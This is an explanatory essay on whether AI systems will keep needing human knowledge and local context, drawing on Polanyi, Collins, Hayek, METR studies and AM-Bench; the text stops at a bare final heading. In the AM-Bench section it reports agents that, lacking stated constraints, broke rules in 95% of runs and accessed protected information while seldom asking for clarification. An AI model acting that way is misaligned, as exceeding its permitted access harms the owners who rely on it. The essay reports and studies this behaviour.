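# Whether AI systems will keep needing human knowledge and context

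## What people know and how machines learn it

Today's widely used AI systems owe most of their abilities to people. They learned from text people wrote, worked examples people recorded to train them, and people's judgments of their answers. A lot of what people know has never reached AI systems in these ways. Some of it may never reach them, and some may within a few years, after which the people who hold it would have little left to teach. Which outcome is more likely depends a good deal on the kind of knowledge, and the main distinctions between kinds of knowledge predate AI.

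In an invented example, similar to a real case described below, an engineer looks after the labelling machine in a bottling plant. On some afternoons the machine jams, and she stops the jams by turning the glue heater down a few degrees. The manual gives the working range of the glue. This is explicit knowledge, which someone has written down or readily could. The heater's sensor has read five degrees high since a repair in March. This is local context, a fact about one workplace, project, person or moment that an outsider would have to discover or be told. She knows when to turn the heater down because the rollers sound different shortly before a jam, but she cannot describe the difference. This is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully state. She also knows that the plant manager would rather ship a few crooked labels than stop the line in the week of a big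 order. This is knowledge of what people want, and studying the machine would not reveal it.

These categories overlap. The engineer could write the fact about the sensor on a sticky note in ten seconds, but she couldn't write down the sound of the rollers, which is just as local.

### Skill that resists description

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its name and summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already set out the reasoning. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small muscular acts that she is aware of only through their joint result. If she turned her full attention to the separate acts, her coordination would break down. Polanyi thought that recognising a face, diagnosing a disease at the bedside and identifying an insect work in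 the same way, through clues that the knower relies on without attending to them.

He had some experimental support. Two psychologists, Lazarus and McCleary, briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which ones those were, they named the wrong ones. A person's account of her own skill can therefore be false as well as incomplete, so interviewing the engineer may not be a reliable way to learn her trick.

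Polanyi held that people can teach each other to ride bicycles without being able to say all they know, because such teaching relies on the pupil's own intelligent effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to tell him. Polanyi also granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though he thought they could never capture the whole skill. His claim is therefore about what the knower can say. It does not rule out learning a skill from examples or studying it with instruments.

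### The laboratories that could not copy a laser

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied how well written instructions convey a technique by following the spread of one piece of equipment, the TEA laser. This gas laser runs at atmospheric pressure, and a Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, for *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later went to the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. The laser was a shrewd choice because a working laser clearly showed that a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build one.

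Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that managed to copy it learned how through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges, and four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a long period. Respondents also described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both failed.

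Secrecy explains some of this. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. But failures also happened when everyone was open, because the laboratories with working lasers did not themselves know what made them work. Only his earlier experience led a scientist at the Canadian laboratory to notice that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, a component that people then thought insignificant. He is the real-life counterpart of the engineer with the glue heater. In another case, a source laboratory shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group found this impossible. A second group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked perfectly well.

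Collins left open the possibility that written instructions could be enough. He allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything, and he had picked a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge is easy to see there. By the time he published, a far more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American group was trying to build the device from it, and had begun by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

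The laser builders lacked more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person can do with their body but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by taking part in that community's life. Collins uses "tacit" more broadly than Polanyi, since relational knowledge includes things that people keep secret or never thought to mention.

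In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins wrote that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational. He used the example of a master baker to show how the kinds of knowledge mix. In his account, machines can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on collective knowledge. He holds that people can in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge but cannot spell out collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

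This classification weakens the popular argument, based on the laser study, that machines cannot acquire what experts know. Collins points out that all three kinds of knowledge feel the same to the person who lacks them, so the failure of written instructions shows that something is missing but not which kind. If the missing knowledge is relational, the expert loses the advantage once somebody asks the right question.

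### Facts that expire

The economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with knowledge that its holders can often state easily. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning by pointing to "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent's work depends on knowing about temporary opportunities, and somebody in every factory knows which machine is idle. These facts are small and held by different people, and many are out of date within days. Statistics cannot convey them to a planner, because statisticians group together items that differ in ways that matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about everything else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, for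 instance, its price rises and its users economise without learning the reason for the shortage.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI undoes much of Hayek's case for local control. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom has some local knowledge and some equipment that is useless without it. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, the firm produces more when they own the equipment, because ownership gives them a reason to keep investing in their knowledge. This theorem matches Hayek's conclusion. If AI can turn the knowledge into something that headquarters can store and copy, the case for local control weakens, and the gains from coordination favour moving decisions to headquarters.

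Everything then depends on whether AI can do that. The examples in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include Walmart's analysis of its sales data, which can now beat a shopkeeper's memory of who likes peppermint ice cream, and the driving data from fleets of autonomous vehicles. In both cases, a device had already recorded the fact. A till logs every tub of ice cream, but nothing in the bottling plant logged that the sensor read high after its repair. A plant that checked the heater against a second thermometer would have a record of that too, so the boundary between what AI can learn and what only people know moves with what people choose to measure, and a more capable model alone does not move it.

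### How a current model learns

Developers of a large language model start with text prediction. They gather an enormous collection of writing and computer code and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.39 at 25% and 0.69 at 50%. Many rounds of this produce a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of explicit knowledge but only continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions.

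Demonstrations come next. A demonstration is a recorded example of someone doing the task, such as a lawyer's answer to a client's query, and the model learns to imitate it by the same prediction rule. (Developers also use examples that another model produced.)

Models then learn from human ratings. In a preference comparison, a person looks at two outputs and says which is better. Developers use these comparisons to fit a second model that gives every output a score $r$, so that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of judgements should favour A. The score serves as the reward when the language model goes through reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. An expert can also write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer,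 and a model can apply it to thousands of answers that the expert never sees.

Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that a computer calculates automatically, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests or whether a number matches the known answer. People may still choose the problems and write the tests, but they don't have to show the model a solution.

Training happens before a model is deployed, and its weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use. Information about a particular customer or the day's events therefore has to come through its input, as instructions, documents, search results, sensor readings or notes saved from an earlier session.

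Different parts of the engineer's knowledge would reach an AI system at different points. The manual was probably in the training text. The system would almost certainly have to learn about the March repair during use. For the sound of the rollers, the plant could record them and mark which recordings came before a jam, or let a controller experiment if it had bottles to spare. Writers disagree about whether AI systems can learn tacit knowledge from examples at all. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that someone must first put it into words, while Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined.

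Some sceptical arguments apply mainly to the text-prediction stage. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, discuss a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they would ignore a professionally written paper from the fringe of their field. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style was wrong, and they recognised the type of paper as cranky. Physicists learn such judgement largely through conversation in closed groups of experts, so a model trained on published writing would miss it, especially at the research front. This is a convincing account of what a text collection leaves out, but a weaker case for a limit on the finished system, because a developer can pay a physicist to write demonstrations or rate answers. Collins and Thorne say they are analysts, not prophets, and allow that people may put corrections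 in by hand.

### Needing people to learn, to operate and to aim

"Machines will always need us" can mean that they need people to provide what they learn from, to help them operate, or to set their goals. A machine can need people in one of these ways but not the others. A spam filter trained on messages that people sorted by hand needed those people in order to learn, but it may then run for months unattended. A thermostat learned nothing from anyone and operates alone, but it is useless until someone decides how warm the room should be. A newly hired expert has finished most of her learning but still needs colleagues to tell her where things are during her first month.

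Writers often argue for one of the claims but conclude another. The Brookings commentary draws on 668 estimates of effect from 102 randomised trials of employment programmes. Measured features of the programmes and their settings explained about 30% of the variation in results. The commentary suggests that practitioners' unrecorded skill may explain some of the remaining 70%, and concludes that AI will keep needing people alongside it. But the remainder also includes measurement error and missing variables, as the commentary acknowledges. Even if skill explained all of it, that would show only that a model trained on documents has not learned the skill. It would leave open whether such a model could learn it another way and then do the work alone.

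Hayek's essay supports two of the claims, which is perhaps why readers mix them up. The man on the spot knows facts, so anyone who acts without him acts badly. Hayek also wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", which are aims rather than facts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model deals with the facts. It takes the value of what the firm produces as given, so moving the café manager's knowledge to headquarters changes who can decide but doesn't settle what the customers wanted. Whether a machine could learn people's wishes well enough to stop asking is a further problem, since those wishes may change.

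### Two ways for teaching to end

A teaching period is the time when people can still improve a system by what they tell or show it. It can end because the system no longer needs their help, or because they can no longer help even though the system still has much to learn.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes another case, in which the learners eventually no longer needed their teacher. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire has a quality factor, a measure of how long a crystal rings after a knock, of up to 400 million at room temperature. No Western group had measured much above 50 million. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow, without success. The Glasgow team then tried twenty ways of hanging the crystal and failed again (partly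 because their visitor had left them a poor crystal, as they later found). He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week the reading passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Learning from people can also end because they have nothing more to teach, as with the TEA laser. One of its developers told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted one another. Another respondent said that big TEA lasers ran perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. A pupil could have learned everything these people knew and still had a laser that failed most days, and further visits would not have helped. A machine learner reaches the same point when its teachers can no longer tell which of two outputs is better, or when their corrections hurt as often as they help.

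In both endings, extra lessons stop producing improvement, so the effect of more teaching is not enough to tell them apart. That takes a measure of success that does not depend on the teacher's opinion. The physicists had one because they could see whether the laser fired. When the only measure is an expert's rating and the ratings level off, a developer may have no way of knowing whether the machine has no faults left or still has faults that the expert cannot find.

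Knowledge can also stop being needed even if the learner never acquires it. One way a difficult experiment becomes routine, according to Collins, is that it gets packaged as a "turnkey" device that replaces the need for tacit knowledge. Commercial TEA lasers were on sale by 1974, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. The bottling plant might likewise buy a labeller that does not jam, and then nobody would have to learn what the engineer hears in the rollers.

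Local context is different because the need to teach it recurs as circumstances change. Hayek held that economic problems arise only as a consequence of change. If someone at a plant has taught a machine to correct a faulty sensor's readings by five degrees, that correction becomes a five-degree error when the plant replaces the sensor. Either a person then tells the machine about the new sensor, or the machine has to find out for itself.

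## Measuring what a system lacks because it lacks context

When a system sets the glue heater wrongly, its owner needs to know whether it lacked a fact or the ability to use one. A sentence about the faulty sensor may be enough to fix the error, but more information will not help if the system cannot work out what a false reading implies.

An evaluator can tell these apart by running the same tasks with and without the information that people on site hold, and having people attempt both versions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the bottling company collects 100 past faults and asks its engineer to write down everything relevant she knows about them, except the answers. The system fixes 30 faults without her notes and 70 with them. The engineer fixes 90. An equally skilled engineer from another plant, who has never seen this machine, fixes 35 without the notes and 85 with them.

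With the notes, the system identified 40 more faults, so missing information accounted for at least that much of its shortfall. It still trails the engineer by 20. The visitor reached 85 with the same notes, so about 15 of those 20 are due to ability. Even a skilled visitor with the notes missed the other 5, probably because the notes leave out the sound of the rollers and whatever the engineer forgot to mention. Without the visitor's score, the company could not have told whether the remaining gap came from a weak system or bad notes. The split between information and ability is rough, because a more able system would also have guessed more of what the notes contain without seeing them.

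Before any of this can start, somebody has to find out what the people on site know. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose doing this through interviews, workshops and document reviews, and use a rail operator's hiring tool as an example. They warn that evaluators who skip this step may credit or blame the model for effects of the workflow or of people's incentives. They expect software to summarise policies and logs well enough, but think evaluators will usually have to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure from the staff.

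Most published benchmarks test systems only when they have the information they need. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates technical difficulty, which remains when a worker has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act, from organisational difficulty, which comes from having to obtain them. In its example, a human resources employee must determine some colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and the memories of several people, some of whom have left. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, the paper counts only 118 (23%) that claim to cover even one organisational condition. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made tests and training data, so they have some interest in the answer, but anyone can check the count against the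 benchmarks' own descriptions.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made a small comparison between people with and without context. METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Most of the people METR times are outsiders to the task. In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects the times on real work.

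They took five recent issues (bug reports and change requests) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, which made six tasks. The repository's maintainers had resolved the issues as part of their job, and outside contractors tried four of the tasks. Maintainers then scored the work as they would review any proposed change, giving 1 for code they could merge as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

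| Task | Maintainer (min) | Contractor (min) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step that crashes | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 | 1 |
| Reweighting in a statistical routine | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
| Half of the split issue (slight variant) | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 | 1 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long, and on the reweighting task 113 minutes did not even buy a finished job.

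The contractors lacked some general knowledge as well as local context. Some did not know DVC, a tool for managing data files, or had to remind themselves what bootstrapping meant in statistics. The three models that METR tried on the same tasks, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, knew these things but had trouble with the wider codebase. The contractors therefore differ somewhat from the visiting engineer in the invented example. The ratio reflects both missing context and missing general knowledge, and language models have plenty of general knowledge.

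The contractors' times nevertheless predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. Adding comments to ten files was the easiest job for the maintainers, but the models failed it in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the work of a person with little context. Context also helped with marking. Maintainers' marks for the same work correlated with each other at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors' marks, and maintainers took 3.5 minutes to mark each attempt, while contractors took 8.

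### What the ratio would do to a time horizon

If these ratios held generally, they could be used to convert outsiders' time into a maintainer's time. For a model with a horizon of one hour in outsiders' time, the ratio of 18.6 (93 minutes against 5) would give about 3 minutes of a maintainer's time, and the ratio of 5.65 (113 minutes against 20) would give nearly 11. A model that seemed able to take over an hour's work would then save a maintainer only a few minutes, less the time needed to check the result.

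The correction changes a forecast less than its size suggests. If horizons double at a steady rate, dividing them by $k$ delays any milestone by $\log_2 k$ doublings, which is 2.5 doublings for the smaller ratio and 4.2 for the larger. At the doubling time of 218 days that Kwa and colleagues use in one extrapolation, the delay is 18 to 30 months. If horizons doubled every four months, it would be 10 to 17 months.

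These numbers are not a reliable basis for planning. They come from only four pairs of times in one repository, and METR designed most of the tasks behind its horizons to need little context. A maintainer would have much less of an advantage on those tasks, so dividing a published horizon by 18 overcorrects for that advantage.

The table gives another reason for doubt. The ratios differ by a factor of more than three, while the extra minutes all fall between 64 and 93. This would happen if an outsider needed about 80 minutes to get to know the repository, whatever the job. On a ten-hour job, the same 80 minutes would make a ratio of only 1.13. Four pairs are too few to establish this pattern, and long jobs presumably draw on more context than short ones. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute anything of value. But forecasts are mainly about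 long jobs, and the ratios from 5-minute jobs may be a very poor guide to those.

### Developers who knew their own code

METR also ran a field experiment with people who had plenty of context. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real issues, and nearly every issue was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but the issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

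That result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, and it should no longer settle an argument about what AI does for programmers. The study's evidence on the reasons for the result is still more useful. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including the developers' undocumented knowledge of their repositories. One developer said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. Another said that his team knew which data would pass through the code, and so kept a particular line for an unusual case of backwards compatibility. He found this very hard to convey to the model.

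These are developers' comments. The researchers did not vary how much the AI was told, so their trial cannot show how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing context. They found that AI slowed developers down more on issues of a familiar type and on issues they could do from memory. This could be because the developers knew things the model lacked, but it could also be because an expert working from memory is already fast, which leaves little time to save. Developers sometimes lacked local knowledge too. One reported that Cursor had found a helper function for tests in the developer's own project that the developer had not known existed.

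METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) announced that it considered the data unreliable. The raw estimates were that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). But more developers than before had refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and had difficulty saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was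 probably larger than its estimates.

The earlier trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalled withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second sample, which lacks the tasks developers withheld. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

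METR has since tried other methods, each with a large caveat:

- In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the records of seven staff members suggested that they did AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The analysis treats this as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity.
- In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording, and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.
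- In July, METR (2026) took up a report by the AI developer Anthropic that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. On the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before, METR's economic models all put the resulting gain in a researcher's output at more than a factor of 2.

By 2026, then, AI was probably speeding up even developers who knew their code well, though nobody has properly measured by how much. These developers may have been supplying the missing context themselves, in their instructions and corrections, so even a large speedup wouldn't show that the systems had acquired it. None of these methods separates the developer's contribution from the agent's.

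### Removing the goal, the context or the constraints

Measuring how missing information affects a system requires removing it on purpose. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) does this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has a full version and six versions with a gap in the goal (what the result should be), the context (which inputs and sources to use, and how to submit the result) or the constraints (what the system may touch, and what needs approval). For each of the three, one version makes the information ambiguous and another leaves it out.

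In a sales-report task, for example, the full version names the authoritative data source. The ambiguous version refers only to the available sources, and the version with missing context gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report. Huang and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tools. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

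| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
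| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Most runs ended unfinished when the agents lacked a clear goal. Most also failed when the agents lacked clear context, and these runs used far more text, perhaps because the agents had to find and compare possible sources. When a constraint was missing, the agents finished as often as they did with full information, but they broke a rule in 95% of runs. This failure is worse for whoever owns the system because the output would have looked fine.

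The last row needs some care because Huang and colleagues supplied tools that reached protected information, removed the instruction not to use it, and still marked the runs against the original rule. A human contractor with the same instructions might have broken the rule too, but no people attempted the tasks, so AM-Bench covers only half of the procedure. A sensible newcomer might have guessed some of the rules, in which case part of the failure is a lack of ability. The size of the falls also depends on what the researchers chose to remove, so it does not measure how much a typical manager leaves out.

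An agent can ask for missing information, but these agents seldom did. They asked in roughly one run in ten in three of the harnesses, and in about one in four in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by giving each run in which the agent asked a question the same system's average success rate on the full version. On that assumption, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. An agent has less reason to ask about a constraint when nothing suggests that one exists, and success with missing constraints rises only from 0 to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked in about one run in 25.

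The gaps also changed which models did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led the five models on the full versions but ranked fourth and fifth by average score on the versions with gaps. A buyer who picks a model by its score on fully specified tasks may pick the wrong one for a workplace where instructions are usually incomplete. Huang and colleagues point to two related benchmarks that could help. LHAW removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking the user. UnderSpecBench records whether agents act on the wrong target or exceed their authority when instructions for running software systems are vague.

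### Why a fact is missing, and how to supply it

Testing a system with and without a piece of information can show that something is missing. How to supply it depends on whether the system can't access the information, nobody wrote it down, or the system received it once but didn't retain it.

Inaccessible information exists in a record that the system cannot open, like a merger agreement in a lawyer's private folder. The remedy is permission and a working search tool, although some people deliberately keep what they know private. An evaluator can check whether access is the problem by pasting the document into the system's input and running the task again. Some facts are scattered over several records. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) calls context "implicit" when someone could in principle infer it from other information. She mentions Unblocked,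 a tool whose makers hope to reconstruct a software project's background from notes and conversations, which requires access to all the internal discussions.

Giving a system access to context may not help if the system does not look at it. In one of METR's tests, Kwa and colleagues told agents that a file on the same machine described the programming interface they had to use. The agents typically guessed at the interface and read the file only after an error. They lacked a skill, though someone who saw only their scores could conclude that they lacked information. Newer models may well have more of this skill than those of early 2025.

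Information that was never written down has to come from a person or an instrument. Shaw describes a chemical company that moved its operators into a central control room, where they could see data from all over the plant, and found that it had less control than it expected. As they walked around the plant, the operators had been anticipating trouble from small signs, such as a new smell, a changed sound or a whiff of oil, and none of these reached the control room. A company can learn about such signs through interviews if people can describe them. Otherwise it needs microphones and other sensors, and some employers go further and record their staff at work.

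Sometimes there is nobody to interview about the missing context. Shaw retells the experience of an engineer named Binns, whose software collected data about semiconductor wafers for internal use. When he changed what it collected, other teams complained because they had come to depend on data he had never meant them to see. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble, because teams that had compensated for it would then overcompensate. Binns could not have told a machine about this dependence because he did not know of it. The remedy is to make changes gradually and watch what breaks, which a machine could do as well as a person if it receives the complaints.

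A more capable model will not necessarily be able to infer unwritten reasons from the written result. Shaw reports that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to work out the design of programs from their code. These attempts mostly recovered the modules and their connections, but mostly missed the abstractions that had led to that structure.

A system's failure to retain information is easier to recognise. Someone corrects the system on Monday and it does the job properly, but on Tuesday it makes the same mistake again. The remedy is some form of memory, though there is a longer dispute about how well memory can work.

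### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set off much of that dispute with an essay in June 2025. Patel (2025) argued that large companies were not using language models to transform their work because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for producing his own podcast. He blamed missing capabilities rather than stodgy management, above all the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. An employee gets better at her job as her manager corrects her, often in ways that neither of them could write down, but a model with fixed weights starts each job as it started the first unless someone has saved the lessons and put them in its input.

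*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added a dilemma about the practice environments that developers were paying for, in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Either models would soon learn such skills on the job, which would make the practice pointless, or they would not, in which case artificial general intelligence was not imminent. But the practice could still be worthwhile even if models could learn on the job, because teaching a skill once and copying it to every user may be cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. Companies likewise run training courses for people who could have learned by themselves.

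Patel predicted that in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, which would be progress, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical of progress. He remarked that once the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make AI do something, it is done, which suggests a way around the problem. The model has learned nothing, but the lesson is in his tool, so every later run can use it. This works for whatever he can express as an instruction or a program. It helps much less with skills that people can't describe, like that of the engineer at the bottling plant.

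Developers have three main ways to make up for fixed weights. They can keep a long history in the model's input, which preserves the details, but the model must process them again every time, and the history eventually exceeds the input limit. They can have the system write notes for later sessions, which takes less computation, but someone or something must decide what to save and notice when a note is out of date. Or they can train the weights further on the new experience. That might capture skill that no note could express, but it may also damage the model's existing abilities, and a company may not want its private facts in weights that others use.

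The evidence from 2026 counts against the commercial side of Patel's argument, at least in software. A working codebase is full of local context, yet people who knew theirs well had become unwilling to give up AI, even for pay. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, a company can get a great deal of work out of models that do not learn as employees do. Software may be an unusually favourable case, because agents can read the code that other agents wrote in earlier sessions. Sales teams and hospital wards record much less of their work.

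These studies provide little evidence about retention. Huang and colleagues ran each AM-Bench task in an isolated container, and METR's estimates count what a person and an agent achieve together. Neither compares a system's fiftieth job in a workplace with its first. An employer could compare them by giving a system and a new recruit the same fifty related jobs, with the same corrections along the way, and then running the system again with its memory wiped after each job. If the system improves only when it keeps its memory, the memory works, and any lead the recruit has built up by the end is a fair measure of what Patel says is missing. A few of the later jobs should contradict an earlier correction, to test whether the system can also drop an outdated lesson.

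## Ways of passing an expert's knowledge to a machine

When an expert corrects an AI system on the job, the correction reaches only that system in that workplace. To give every copy of a model the expert's skill, a developer has to put it into the training or the standard instructions. How much of the skill is passed on depends on what the developer asks the expert to do. She can explain her reasoning, do the work while a device records it, choose between two attempts, or write a marking scheme.

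### Interviews turned into rules

In the 1970s, researchers mostly asked experts to explain what they knew. A programmer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the answers as if-then rules, tested them on old cases and showed the specialist the cases the rules got wrong. The specialist then added a rule or amended one. The machine received the rules and a program that chained them together to reach a conclusion. Researchers called the combination an expert system.

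MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford, had roughly 500 rules about serious bacterial infections. According to one rule, approximately, if a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the bacteria are *Bacteroides*. Doctors had to supply the 0.7 as well as the rest of the rule. In 1979, Yu and colleagues published a test on ten cases of meningitis, in which eight specialists judged treatments without knowing who had chosen them. These evaluators found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, and those of five Stanford specialists between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time. Hospitals still did not use MYCIN routinely, partly because a doctor had to type in answers to a long series of questions.

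The method could work, at least in a narrow field, but it was slow. Each field needed its own months or years of interviews with specialists who had little time to spare. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped start this line of research, argued in 1977 that such programs owed their power to the knowledge they contained rather than to clever reasoning, and that acquiring this knowledge was the bottleneck.

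More interviews don't always help either. If the engineer at the bottling plant gave the rule "when the rollers sound wrong, turn the heater down", somebody would still have to define "wrong", and she can't. She might also sincerely give a false rule, like the people in Polanyi's example who named the wrong syllables. A system built from such rules also has no way to handle a case that none of them fits.

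Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed in unexpected cases because they lacked common sense, so in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand. His staff entered statements in formal logic about facts too obvious for any encyclopedia to include, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough common sense to learn the rest by reading ordinary text. The project has taken more than a thousand person-years of work and holds millions of statements, but Cyc never became able to learn enough from reading to replace the staff. Language models later picked up a great deal of common sense from text that nobody had written for that purpose. Cyc still has one advantage, because people can look up and correct individual statements in it.

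Interviewing experts has recently returned in a form that takes less work. A language model already has most of the general knowledge that Cyc's staff typed in, so the expert only has to supply what is specific to her workplace, and she can do it in ordinary language. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for this in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, which they tried with partners in school assessment, health care and the prediction of financial distress. They sort an organisation's constraints by whether anyone has written them down, whether they can change during the work, and whether they are binding or only advisory. They then store the constraints as documents, databases or rules that the model can use.

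The most useful part of their procedure is a loop. The model produces an answer and a person reviews it. If the review reveals a requirement nobody had listed, the team adds it and runs the same case again. At an audit office, this exposed inconsistencies in the office's criteria, which the auditors then refined. People who can't list their rules in advance can often say what is wrong with a particular answer, so the loop should capture much of what Collins calls relational knowledge, though it won't capture knowledge like the sound of the rollers.

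### Polanyi's paradox

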